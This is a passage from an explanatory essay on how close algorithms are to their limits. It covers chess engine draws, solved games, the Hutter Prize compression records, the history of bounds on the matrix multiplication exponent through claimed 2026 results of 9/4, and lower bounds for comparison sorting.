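The inference from many draws to near-perfect play is much weaker. A typical inaccuracy leaves a drawn position drawn, so if the starting position is forgiving, engines could make many small errors and still draw almost every game. A perfect opponent might exploit those errors in ways that today's engines miss.

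Engines can also draw because they make the same mistakes. If both misjudge a winning plan, neither plays it or gets punished for allowing it. This is plausible for Stockfish and Leela, which met in six successive TCEC finals, because Stockfish's networks learn from Leela's evaluations.

Draw rates also depend on the test conditions, so a draw rate means little unless the openings, thinking time and software are known. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026), artificially weakened copies of Stockfish drew 1.1 percent of their games at a nominal rating of 1320 and 16.2 percent at 2500. The pattern did not reproduce when the games ran on other hardware with independently written code.

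Pairs of games from the same opening, with the engines switching sides, give a more direct test. Every opening position has a fixed outcome with best play, so two perfect players would either draw both games or win one each. Any pair that doesn't end level therefore contains at least one mistake that changed the result. Stockfish beat Reckless in the 100-game TCEC final of 2026 (Chessdom, *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*), by 59 points to 41 (*TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026). One engine can gain at most two points on the other in a pair, so the 18-point margin required such mistakes in at least nine of the 50 pairs. The finalists are therefore still some way from perfect play in difficult positions, even though they might almost never lose from the normal starting position.

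Estimates of a perfect player's rating are little more than guesses. In the forum discussion *Progress over the last 18 years* (2024), Laight looked at how draws rise with rating and suggested that a player becomes unbeatable at around 4200. Stockfish was then rated about 3640, which would leave 560 points to gain, or about 12 years of progress at 45 points a year. But Pohl's list rated Stockfish at 3852 only weeks later, so a number from one list doesn't carry over to another. The perfect player's lead would also depend on the openings. If it beat Stockfish in 5 percent of games from balanced openings and drew the rest, it would lead by 17 points. From unbalanced openings, where Stockfish makes more serious mistakes, it might lead by hundreds.

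### Games whose limit is known

Researchers have found the outcome of perfect play in some games simpler than chess. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, is a draw. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports the same result for 8-by-8 Othello, which has about 10^28. In the 1980s a program on an early IBM PC could already play the last 14 moves of Othello perfectly, according to Computational Complexity's *Othello. Solved* (2023). The difficulty was connecting such endings to the start of the game.

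Takizawa began by listing all 2,958,551 distinct positions with 50 empty squares, treating mirror images and rotations as the same. Edax, a strong Othello program, estimated the outcome of each in ten seconds, and Takizawa spent longer on positions that looked close to a draw. The estimates helped direct the search for a proof but could not replace it, because a strong program's estimate that a position is level may be wrong.

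The results for checkers and Othello make it more plausible that chess is a draw too, though in Connect Four, another solved game, the first player can force a win. Proving that a game is a draw does not show how close the best programs had come to perfect play before the proof. Testers could measure this by giving a program access to the solution and recording its lead over the strongest ordinary program across many different openings. This would take further calculation, because a proof for the starting position alone does not cover every opening. In chess, the same comparison is possible only for endings with seven pieces or fewer.

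## Lossless compression: entropy and the Hutter Prize record

Data compression, like chess, has a definite limit that nobody can calculate for the most interesting cases. A lossless compressor rewrites a file in fewer bits, and a matching decompressor restores the original exactly. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that no such method can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the source. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, and existing methods get extremely close to that. The entropy of English text is unknown because nobody knows the true probabilities of what people write.

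### Prediction followed by coding

In the strongest text compressors, a model reads the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, and a coder then turns the actual next symbol into bits. A symbol with probability p ideally takes −log₂ p bits, so one with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. *tufazip* (He, 2026), which describes a compressor built on a neural network, notes that doubling the probability of the correct symbol saves exactly one bit.

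Arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the actual symbol's part, divides that among the possible second symbols, and so on. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole text. A predictable text leaves a wide interval, which contains a number that takes few digits to write. The decompressor runs the same model, so it makes the same divisions and recovers the text one symbol at a time.

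Coding therefore has almost no room left to improve. Arithmetic coding wastes a couple of bits on a long sequence (Greene, *Compression and Intelligence*, 2026). The remaining gains have to come from better prediction, where the limit is much harder to find. Modelling is not computable, which means that no program can find the best model for every file (Mahoney, *Data Compression Explained*, 2010). A programmer can prove that a file fits into 110 MB by producing the compressed version, but there is no comparable way to prove that it cannot fit into 50 MB.

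Language models are trained on the same objective. Their training loss is the average number of bits needed to encode the next token (a word or piece of a word), so a lower loss means a shorter compressed text. Any such model can serve as a compressor. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that a compressor can also be turned into an equally good next-token predictor if its outputs keep the same order as its inputs. Without that condition, the conversion can fail if a basic form of secure cryptography is possible.

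### How much entropy English has

In 1951 Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having a person guess a text one character at a time, from the 26 letters and the space, and recording how many guesses each character took. Someone who guessed in exactly the same way could rebuild the text from those numbers, so the entropy of the numbers gives an upper limit on the entropy of the text. With 100 letters of context, Shannon's range was 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. The lower end assumes that the person guessed as well as possible, so a better guesser could show that the true entropy is below 0.6.

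Later estimates mostly fall near the top of the range. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King asked people to bet on the next letter instead of guessing it, and arrived at about 1.3 bits per character. Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM used a computer model in 1992 to get an upper bound of 1.75 bits, on text that included capitals and punctuation. In 2019 Geng Ren, Shuntaro Takahashi and Kumiko Tanaka-Ishii repeated Shannon's experiment with many online workers and got 1.22 bits. All these figures depend on how well particular people or programs predicted the text, so they don't settle what the limit is.

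### The Hutter Prize and its records

Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, launched a prize in 2006 for compressing Wikipedia, on the theory that good compression requires something like understanding. The first contest used 100 MB of text. In February 2020 the organisers moved to a 1 GB file and raised the fund tenfold to €500,000 (Bowery, 2020, *Hutter Prize Goes Big*). The larger file holds the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia of 3 March 2006 (Mahoney, 2006, *About the Test Data*).

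The Hutter Prize rules count the combined size of the compressor and a self-extracting archive, so entrants gain nothing by hiding text inside the program. Each program may use 10 GB of memory and 100 GB of disk, but no graphics processor (GPU). The time limit depends on the machine's speed and is about 49 hours on one core of the organisers' test laptop. Programs may be tuned to this one file and fail on every other. A new record must be at least 1 percent smaller than the last, which earns €5,000, and larger gains earn proportionally more.

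The Hutter Prize's official list, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, gives the following records. The last column is the total size divided by the length of the original, counting each byte as one character.

| Date | Author and program | File | Total size (MB) | Gain | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2006 | Mahoney, paq8f (baseline) | 100 MB | 18.32 | – | 1.47 |
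| Sep 2006 | Rhatushnyak, paq8hp5 | 100 MB | 17.07 | 6.8% | 1.37 |
| May 2007 | Rhatushnyak, paq8hp12 | 100 MB | 16.48 | 3.5% | 1.32 |
| May 2009 | Rhatushnyak, decomp8 | 100 MB | 15.95 | 3.2% | 1.28 |
| Nov 2017 | Rhatushnyak, phda9 | 100 MB | 15.28 | 4.2% | 1.22 |
| Jul 2019 | Rhatushnyak, phda9 1.8 (baseline) | 1 GB | 116.67 | – | 0.93 |
| May 2021 | Margaritov, starlit | 1 GB | 115.35 | 1.1% | 0.92 |
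| Jul 2023 | Kumar, fast-cmix | 1 GB | 114.16 | 1.0% | 0.91 |
| Feb 2024 | Orav, fx-cmix | 1 GB | 112.58 | 1.4% | 0.90 |
| Sep 2024 | Orav and Knoll, fx2-cmix | 1 GB | 110.79 | 1.6% | 0.89 |

The 2024 program by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll was still the most recent winner in April 2026. After the first six months, gains averaged about 1 percent a year on both files, though there was no award between 2009 and 2017, and the record fell by 3 percent in the fourteen months to September 2024. The small gains on the larger file partly reflect the rules, since anyone who reaches a 1 percent gain has a reason to submit before a rival does.

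The drop from 1.22 to 0.93 bits in the middle of the table is mostly due to the larger file. In Mahoney's separate ranking of compressors, the same version of phda9 needs 1.20 bits per character on the 100 MB file and 0.93 on the full gigabyte. A longer file gives the program more text to learn from as it compresses.

The 2024 figure of 0.89 falls inside Shannon's range, but the two measure different things. Shannon's text had only letters and spaces, while the Wikipedia file also has capitals, digits, punctuation, foreign characters, links and formatting codes. Some of these are harder to predict than letters, and others take almost no bits to encode. Shannon's guesser saw at most 100 letters of context but had a lifetime's knowledge of English. A compressor can use everything earlier in the file, but any knowledge it starts with adds to the byte count. Nobody has worked out the net effect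 of these differences.

### Where the gains came from

The winning programs use context mixing, in which many small models each predict the next bit from a different context, such as the last few characters, the current word or the position in a table. A mixer combines the predictions, giving more weight to models that have recently predicted well in similar contexts. Bowery (2024) points out that prize winners have used next-symbol prediction since 2006, long before it became the standard way to train chatbots.

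Anything added to the decompressor must save more space than it takes up. The first winner, paq8hp5, had a decompressor about 139 KB larger than the baseline's, but its compressed text was 1.39 MB smaller, a saving of about ten bytes for each byte added.

Artemiy Margaritov's starlit, the 2021 winner, reordered the articles to put similar ones near each other. The models adapt as they process the text, so one article makes the next on the same subject easier to predict.

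The 2023 record came more from speed than from better prediction. In June 2021 Knoll submitted cmix-hp, which Hutter told him was too slow by any measure in the thread *Re: HKCP Time* (Hutter and Mahoney 2021). Two years later, Saurabh Kumar's fast-cmix won with almost the same result. By Mahoney's count, which excludes the size of the compressor, cmix-hp reached 113.71 MB and fast-cmix 113.75 MB. The time limit has since been raised from 50,000 hours divided by the machine's speed score, the formula in the 2021 thread, to 70,000 hours divided by that score. Part of the later progress may therefore come from 40 percent more computation.

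Both 2024 winners improved how the program handles Wikipedia's structure. The developer's notes for *fx-cmix* describe new models that recognise links, tables, lists, quotations and paragraphs. *fx2-cmix* added language processing, a new article order and changes to the mixer. Fraser (2026), in *The Hutter Prize*, says it is unclear whether the winners are learning language or formatting, and suspects that recent entries are overfitted to the file. Testing the programs on a different Wikipedia extract of the same length would show how much of the gain carries over.

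### Compressors without the prize's limits

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same gigabyte as the prize, without the prize's limits on time, memory and hardware. The first four rows below come from its March 2026 ranking.

| Program | Method | Total size (MB) | Bits per character | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | repeated strings | 322.6 | 2.58 | under 2 minutes |
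| fx2-cmix | context mixing | 110.4 | 0.88 | 76 hours |
| cmix v21 | context mixing | 108.2 | 0.87 | 173 hours |
| nncp v3.2 | Transformer | 107.3 | 0.86 | 67 hours |
| tufazip | Transformer | 105.4 | 0.84 | about a week |
| cmix-neif 2.0 | hybrid | 89.4 | 0.71 | about 49 hours |

The times come from different machines, so they are only roughly comparable. A Transformer is the type of neural network behind modern language models. *NNCP v2* reports that an earlier version of nncp, running on a GPU, compressed the 100 MB file slightly less than cmix did but compressed the 1 GB file more, with a much simpler model. This is probably because an untrained network needs a lot of text before it predicts well.

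tufazip has a way around the charge for model size. The program contains a small pretrained network squeezed into 4.33 MB, which it expands into a much larger one with 163 million adjustable numbers. That network keeps learning as it works through the file. The decompressor repeats the same learning on the text it has already restored, so the final network never has to be stored. This takes two Nvidia B200 GPUs, which the prize doesn't allow.

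The best result on the benchmark fell by 17 percent in the eight months after March 2026, which suggests that the data were not setting the limit in March. It had been reasonable to suspect that they were, because the three best programs finished within 3 percent of one another, although they used quite different methods and one took more than three times the memory of the prize winner. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* (Downing, 2026) reports that twelve hybrid programs, which combine neural networks with other predictors, had since overtaken tufazip. The leader, cmix-neif 2.0, reached 89.35 MB on four processor cores. The 17 percent gain is about as large as the improvement in the prize records on the 100 MB file between 2006 and 2017. The benchmark ranking does not establish that cmix-neif 2.0 meets the prize's rules.

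Speeding up the rest of the program can make room for larger networks. Changes to *cmix-obias*, another 2026 entry, made it 76 percent faster, and it uses the saved time to run a larger neural network that helps combine the predictions. It also includes a trained component of only 23 KB. It is unclear how much of cmix-neif's lead comes from similar steps.

Large language models can compress the file further if their own size is not counted. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind reported in 2023 that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, compressed the gigabyte to 8.3 percent of its length, or about 83 MB. The model takes up about 140 GB, more than a hundred times the size of the original file. Its training data may also have included many of the articles, so 83 MB is not a reliable estimate of what a good predictor would reach on unfamiliar text. cmix-neif comes within about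 8 percent of Chinchilla's result, even with its decompressor included.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026) argues that counting model size in the score now excludes models at the scale where modern AI improves. On a file that compresses to 110 MB, a model larger than that cannot reduce the total size, however well it predicts. The essay proposes instead giving programs a fixed amount of computation and scoring them on future text, which would rule out memorisation without counting model size. It would also let entrants build on earlier winners' predictions.

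### Which causes fit the slow progress

A file 19 percent smaller than the 2024 winner now exists, so the slow gains up to that year were not caused by a nearby limit. A curve fitted to the prize records would not have predicted a file that small.

The rules explain part of the slow pace. They kept out cmix-hp in 2021 and still exclude the GPUs that neural compressors usually need. But cmix-neif runs on ordinary CPU cores, so lack of hardware cannot explain why nobody reached 89 MB earlier.

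The record fits a shortage of people working on the problem. One person, Alexander Rhatushnyak, won all four awards on the smaller file, and there were eight years without a winner. After the prize fund grew, four awards followed within five years. The jump in 2026 came with many new programs. Tufazip ranked second when He submitted it on 7 September, and by 21 November a dozen programs were ahead of it. The timing does not show whether more people produced the new ideas or a new idea attracted more people. If the new idea came first, the older methods were partly exhausted, and combining them with stronger neural networks restarted progress.

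Measuring gains as a percentage of total size also makes them look smaller than they are, because part of the file can never be removed. Nobody knows the smallest possible size, but if it were 80 MB, the 1.6 percent gain in September 2024 would have removed 5.5 percent of what could still be removed.

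## The matrix multiplication exponent: forty years of shrinking gains, then a large drop

Matrix multiplication shows the same pattern as text compression, with decades of small gains and then a large one in 2026, but its progress can be measured by a single number. The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices pairs every row of one with every column of the other. Each of the n² entries in the result takes n multiplications, so the total is n³. The matrix multiplication exponent, written ω, is the smallest power of n to which any method can reduce this total as n grows. It is at least 2, because every method has to produce all n² entries. Many researchers expected it to be exactly 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

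### Seven products instead of eight

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Let one matrix have the rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the other the rows (e, f) and (g, h). The top right entry of the result is af + bh. Strassen computes it as a(f − h) + (a + b)h, where the ah terms cancel. That still takes two multiplications, but a(f − h) is reused in the bottom right entry and (a + b)h in the top left one. Sharing products like this gives all four entries from seven multiplications and 18 additions or subtractions.

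The scheme never swaps the order of two factors, so it still works when a to h are matrices. A program can cut a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix into four blocks 512 wide and apply the same scheme to the blocks as if they were single entries. After ten halvings the blocks are single numbers. For this size, Xataka gives 282,475,249 (7¹⁰) products with Strassen's method and 1,073,741,824 (8¹⁰) with the standard one. With Strassen's method, each doubling of n multiplies the number of products by seven, so the number grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.807. The additions affect only the constant factor.

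Similarly, any fixed scheme that multiplies v-by-v matrices with r products gives an exponent of log r / log v when repeated on nested blocks.

### The record since 1969

Better schemes lowered the upper bound on ω quickly until 1990 and very slowly after that. The last column of the table shows one million raised to the power of each bound, ignoring constant factors. For results from 2020 to 2024, the table lists the preprint year.

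| Year | Researchers | Upper bound on ω | Steps for n = 1 million (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | standard method | 3 | 1,000,000 |
| 1969 | Strassen | 2.8074 | 70,000 |
| 1978 | Pan | 2.7952 | 59,000 |
| 1979 | Bini and colleagues | 2.7799 | 48,000 |
| 1981 | Schönhage | 2.522 | 1,400 |
| 1981 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.4956 | 940 |
| 1986 | Strassen | 2.4785 | 740 |
| 1990 | Coppersmith and Winograd | 2.3755 | 179 |
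| 2010 | Stothers | 2.3737 | 175 |
| 2012 | Vassilevska Williams | 2.3729 | 173 |
| 2014 | Le Gall | 2.372864 | 173 |
| 2020 | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | 2.372860 | 173 |
| 2022 | Duan, Wu and Zhou | 2.371866 | 170 |
| 2023 | Vassilevska Williams, Xu, Xu and Zhou | 2.371552 | 170 |
| 2024 | Alman and colleagues | 2.371339 | 169 |
| Aug 2026 | Dupont and colleagues | 2.371177 | 169 |
| Sep 2026 | OpenAI | 2.258 | 35 |
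| Oct 2026 | OpenAI | 2.25 | 32 |

Between 1969 and 1990 the number of steps at this size fell by a factor of about 390, or about 25 percent a year. Over the next 34 years it fell by about 6 percent in total, or less than 0.2 percent a year. The August 2026 result saved another 0.2 percent. OpenAI's October manuscript then cut the remaining work by a factor of about five.

Some press reports confuse the last few rows. NDTV, for example, gives 2.371177 as the bound in OpenAI's October manuscript. That number comes from *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026), which a group from Google DeepMind and three universities published two months earlier.

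### How the laser method works

Every improvement from 1986 to August 2026 used what Strassen called the laser method. It begins with a small computation that is cheaper than it looks. Strassen's own starting point in 1986 had inputs x₀ to x₅ and y₀ to y₅, and five outputs of the form xᵢy₀ + x₀yᵢ. Done directly, this takes ten multiplications. But if ε is a very small number, then

(x₀ + εxᵢ)(y₀ + εyᵢ) = x₀y₀ + ε(xᵢy₀ + x₀yᵢ) + ε²xᵢyᵢ.

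Subtracting x₀y₀ and dividing by ε leaves the desired output plus an error that shrinks with ε. The scheme uses six multiplications, one for each output and one for x₀y₀. In work that began in 1979, Dario Bini and his colleagues had shown how to turn such approximate schemes into exact ones without changing the exponent.

The ten original products form two small matrix multiplications, one of x₁ to x₅ by the single number y₀ and one of x₀ by y₁ to y₅. Arnold Schönhage had proved in 1981 that a scheme for doing several independent matrix multiplications at once also gives a bound on ω if it uses few scalar multiplications. These two are not independent, because the scheme for them returns only the sums of their results.

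To get independent matrix products, the laser method nests the computation inside itself many times, as Strassen's 1969 scheme does with blocks within blocks. It combines the computation with two rotated versions, in which inputs and outputs trade places, so that the matrices come out square. Each round increases the number of multiplications by a factor of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. After N rounds, 216^N multiplications yield 8^N matrix products, typically of matrices about 5^N wide, but these products still overlap.

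The method then sets most of the variables to zero so that the remaining matrix products share no variables. In Strassen's case, about 4^N products remain. Coppersmith and Winograd later chose which products to keep using sets of whole numbers in which no three are evenly spaced.

The scheme computes 4^N independent products of 5^N-by-5^N matrices using at most 216^N multiplications. For large N, each product takes about 5^(ωN) multiplications, so 4 × 5^ω is at most 216. Therefore 5^ω is at most 54, and ω is at most 2.4785.

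Coppersmith and Winograd lowered the bound on the exponent to 2.3755 with a richer starting computation, and everyone who improved the bound over the next 36 years started from theirs. The gains of 2010 to 2014 came from nesting this computation a few times before the main analysis and treating the result as a single unit, which wastes less when variables are set to zero. In 2022 Duan, Wu and Zhou noticed that the standard analysis discarded matrix products unnecessarily, and they recovered some of them.

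By then, finding a better bound meant solving an enormous optimisation problem. Dupont and colleagues allowed one more level of nesting, which raised the number of adjustable quantities from about 25,000 to 7 million. They searched for good values with the kind of gradient-based training used in machine learning. They then improved the search program with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to code and the changes that score better are kept. The bound fell by 0.000162, of which about 0.000097 came before they used AlphaEvolve. At n = 1 million, the total improvement amounts to 0.2 percent less work.

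### What the barriers ruled out

In 2015 Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall proved that taking ever higher powers of Coppersmith and Winograd's computation, and analysing them with the methods used until then, can never give a bound below 2.3725. The record at the time was 2.372864, so this approach could lower it by at most 0.0004. They also showed that a wide class of variants cannot go below 2.3078.

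Both barrier results apply only to the methods they describe. Duan, Wu and Zhou got below 2.3725 seven years later by changing the analysis. *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) described the 2020 record as the end of the line for a method that researchers had relied on for decades. By 2024 there had been three more records, but together they saved only about 2 percent of the work at n = 1 million.

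Christandl, Vrana and Zuiddam later found a more general barrier, based on how much is lost by going through a starting computation. Suppose the computation takes R multiplications to build but can be used to perform only Q separate multiplications. Its irreversibility is the ratio log R / log Q, measured over many nested copies, and no bound on ω obtained through the computation can be lower than twice its irreversibility. If nothing is lost, the ratio is 1 and the barrier is 2, which rules out nothing. In 2019, Josh Alman put the barrier for Coppersmith and Winograd's computation at about 2.168, so no analysis of that computation, however good, could prove ω = 2, but a proof from a different starting point is still possible.

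By 2020, the gains were tiny, the method everyone was using had a proven limit, and the best upper bound was still well above the only lower bound, n². These facts suggested that the method was exhausted, and the events of 2026 confirmed it. But the record gave no indication of when another method would appear or how much it would lower the exponent.

### From polynomials to 9/4

The new starting point was polynomial multiplication. Multiplying two polynomials with 1,000 coefficients each takes a million products if every coefficient of one is multiplied by every coefficient of the other. But the result has only 1,999 coefficients, so its values at 1,999 points determine it. A program can evaluate both polynomials at those points, multiply the two values at each point, and reconstruct the answer, which takes only 1,999 products. Very little is lost, because 1,000 separate multiplications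 can be recovered from the polynomial product. The irreversibility of polynomial multiplication at this size is therefore at most 1.10, and the barrier is no higher than 2.2. As the polynomials get longer, the barrier falls to 2.

An unreleased OpenAI model wrote the manuscripts. The first, from late September, gave a bound of 2.258, and the second, dated 2 October, gave 9/4, both for matrices of complex numbers. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) each rework the October proof in a form that lets readers see where the gain comes from.

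Part of it comes from a better way to separate overlapping products. Suppose a fast method can multiply one left-hand input by w different right-hand inputs, but the task has w left-hand inputs as well. Pass packs the left-hand inputs into a single polynomial whose value at point 1 is one of them, at point 2 another, and so on, and packs the right-hand inputs in a similar way. The products of these polynomials have 2w − 1 coefficients, so their values at 2w − 1 points determine them. At any single point there is only one left-hand input, so the fast method applies. This increases the work by less than a factor of two, which has no effect on the growth rate, and it discards no products.

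The laser method threw most of them away. Amanov and colleagues show how much this weakened the bound by applying the new separation step to a starting computation of Strassen's. With three outputs, four multiplications do the work of six, and ω is at most 3 log 4 / log 6, or about 2.3212. The laser method got 2.4785 from the same kind of computation in 1986, and the new bound is also lower than any the laser method reached from far more elaborate starting computations.

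The rest of the gain comes from packing extra products into polynomial multiplications. Pass starts from the task of multiplying one polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P_{c+1}. The method multiplies A by each of the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the variable of the polynomials. It then multiplies the results by 1, z, z² and so on, and adds them up. Everything cancels except AP₁ − z^c·AP_{c+1}. If c is large enough, these two terms don't overlap, so AP₁ can be read off, and the products with the differences then give AP₂, AP₃ and the others in turn.

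So far c multiplications have produced c + 1 products, but each difference is one coefficient longer than the original polynomials, which cancels the gain. To achieve a net gain, the scheme uses a small ε, as in the laser method, to fit part of one more product into the empty stretch between the two ends of the sum. This doesn't make the polynomials any longer, so c multiplications now give c + 2 results.

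Doing the same thing in many variables at once multiplies the gains together. For each c, Pass can reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This is about 2.367 for c = 10, which is below the August 2026 record, and about 2.261 for c = 100. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2 and the exponent approaches 9/4.

OpenAI's own 13-page proof bounds ω without building an algorithm. It relies on a theorem of Strassen's about rules that assign a number to each computation. Under these rules, the numbers add and multiply when computations are combined, and no computation gets a larger number than one from which it can be derived. Strassen proved that ω is the highest exponent that any such rule assigns to matrix multiplication, and OpenAI's proof shows that none assigns more than 9/4. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the October release,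 notes that the argument gives no matrix size at which the method would be competitive, and that OpenAI supplied a computer-checkable Lean proof for complex numbers.

Specialists have accepted the upper bound and extended it. On 22 October Amanov and colleagues proved it over every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). Five days later Shpilka (2026) published *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, and on 30 October Pass gave an explicit algorithm for integer matrices. In November Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, replaced the price lists with a tool derived from Coppersmith and Winograd's work. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) gives another proof. An error in OpenAI's manuscript would no longer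 matter much, because several other proofs now support the bound.

The same methods also speed up multiplication of matrices that are not square. Amanov and colleagues show that multiplying an n²-by-n matrix by an n-by-n² matrix takes only slightly more than n⁴ steps. The result has n⁴ entries, so no method can have a better growth rate for this shape.

They also proved that the new method can't give a bound on ω below 9/4. They assigned numbers to computational problems in a way that is consistent with every ingredient of the proof and gives matrix multiplication an exponent of 9/4, so no combination of those ingredients can do better. A new ingredient could help only if it were inconsistent with that assignment. They didn't know whether the assignment is consistent with all possible computations, but pointed out that ω would be exactly 9/4 if it were.

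### The claim that 9/4 is the limit

On 24 November OpenAI released a 111-page manuscript claiming that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. It also gives a lower bound for every n: multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions are used. Earlier lower bounds, such as Markus Bläser's 2.5n², grew only in proportion to n². The new bound exceeds Bläser's when n is greater than about 625.

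Maier describes the proof as an argument by contradiction. It supposes that some algorithm has an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin, and uses that algorithm to compress networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Each node in these networks takes at most three bits as input, and a sorting network provides one such test. Companion manuscripts released on the same day prove a lower bound on the amount of computation these networks need, which holds even when one network tests many lists at once and shares work between them. Repeating the compression would push the amount of computation below that bound, so the faster algorithm cannot exist. Most of the 111 pages are about the compression step. It assigns computations a number that behaves like a distance, and the ratio 9/4 comes from the case of three points joined by a tripod with equal arms.

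OpenAI states that it has formalised the result in Lean. The formal version covers circuits that use constants, inputs, addition, subtraction and multiplication, and counts each operation as one unit. The theorem is that the exponent for these circuits equals 9/4 over every field. The formal version also covers products of rectangular matrices. Unlike the manuscript, it does not allow division and leaves out the exact bound of n^(9/4)/2. The missing division makes little difference to the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that circuits over infinite fields can avoid division without increasing the growth rate.

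A Lean proof also supports a claim only if the formal statement matches that claim. OpenAI packaged the statement for Comparator, a tool that checks that a proof establishes exactly the given theorem from Lean's standard axioms. Maier read the statement and found it short and clear, but did not run Comparator. As of 30 November, he knew of no independent run and no public verdict from a specialist. In October, OpenAI had withdrawn three algebraic geometry manuscripts over a sign error, though none of them had a Lean proof.

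Other mathematicians treat the upper and lower bounds differently. *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026), a paper on optimisation, uses 9/4 as the current upper bound without reservation. *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products Have the Same Arithmetic* (2026) uses the November lower bound for one of its conclusions, but lists it as an assumption. Treating the lower bound as an assumption seems right until someone outside OpenAI has run the Lean check or worked through the proof.

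If the lower bound holds, there was much less room for improvement than people thought. In August 2026 the best method needed about 169 trillion steps at n = 1 million, and the only known minimum was n², or one trillion. The lower bound would allow only about a fivefold reduction from 169 trillion, which the October method has already achieved. Both readings of the slowdown would then have been partly wrong, because the exponent could fall well below 2.371 but not to 2.

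### Which fast methods people use

Hardly any of this progress has reached working software. Programs use a tuned version of the standard method, and the fastest ones add a few levels of Strassen's scheme once matrices are more than about 1,000 wide. Three levels reduce an 8,192-wide product to 343 products of 1,024-wide blocks, a third fewer than the standard method's 512, and a tuned standard routine then multiplies the blocks. The extra additions and memory offset some of the saving.

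AlphaTensor, a 2022 DeepMind system that searches for schemes like Strassen's, found one that multiplied 8,192-wide matrices faster than the standard routine on an Nvidia V100 chip. A commenter in the forum discussion *Paper discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor DeepMind* suspected that the gain came from compiler quirks and that the standard routine had not been seriously optimised.

Neither the laser-method algorithms nor the 9/4 method is used in practice. Pass calls the constant factors of his algorithm enormous. If they were a million times Strassen's, the new method would be faster only for matrices more than about 58 billion wide, which have more than 10²¹ entries. thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that nobody has found a case where the 9/4 method is faster in practice. The 9/4 method does change the calculated growth rate of the many graph and optimisation algorithms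 that use matrix multiplication as a step.

The room for improvement at practical sizes is unknown even if ω is exactly 9/4. At n = 1,024, the November bound shows only that at least about three million multiplications are needed. Strassen's method uses 95 times as many, and the true minimum could be anywhere between the two. Even the 3-by-3 case is not fully solved, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024).

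## After the best growth rate is reached: sorting, Fourier transforms, multigrid and integer multiplication

If the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, later improvements will come mostly from the constant factor. Several older problems reached that stage decades ago, or seemed to, though the evidence differs. For sorting by comparison, a proof shows that n log n is the best possible growth rate. For Poisson's equation, which describes heat and electric potential, the best method takes a number of steps proportional to the length of the answer, and every method needs at least that many to write the answer down. For the Fourier transform and the multiplication of large whole numbers, n log n was only conjectured to be the best possible. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed a lower growth rate for both.

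### Sorting: a proven limit on comparisons

The lower bound for 1,000 names extends to lists of any length. A list of n different items can be in n! orders, where n! is 1 × 2 × 3 × … × n. An algorithm that makes k comparisons can end in at most 2^k ways, and it needs a different ending for every order, so 2^k must be at least n!. Half of the factors in n! are n/2 or larger, so n! is at least (n/2)^(n/2), and k is at least (n/2) log₂(n/2), which grows as n log n. A more exact calculation gives a lower bound of about n log₂ n − 1.44n, which also applies to the average number of comparisons over all orders.

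A million items therefore need at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort takes at most 18.95 million, 2.5 percent more. Part of that gap may be impossible to close. For 12 items the formula gives 29 comparisons, but in 1965 Mark Wells found by exhaustive computer search that the true minimum is 30.

Library sorts, the routines that come with programming languages, still became much faster, because the number of comparisons is a poor guide to running time on a modern processor. The processor guesses the outcome of each comparison and starts on the next instructions without waiting for the result. Quicksort picks one item and splits the list into items smaller and larger than it. It needs the fewest comparisons when the chosen item is near the median, but then each outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss. The processor guesses wrong about half the time and loses about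 15 to 20 clock cycles on each wrong guess.

Branch-free code avoids the guess by storing the outcome of the comparison as 0 or 1 and using that number to calculate where the item goes. In 2016 Stefan Edelkamp and Armin Weiss published BlockQuicksort, which compares a block of 128 items with the chosen item, stores the outcomes, and only then moves the items. On random integers it sorted over 80 percent more items per second than the usual C++ library routine.

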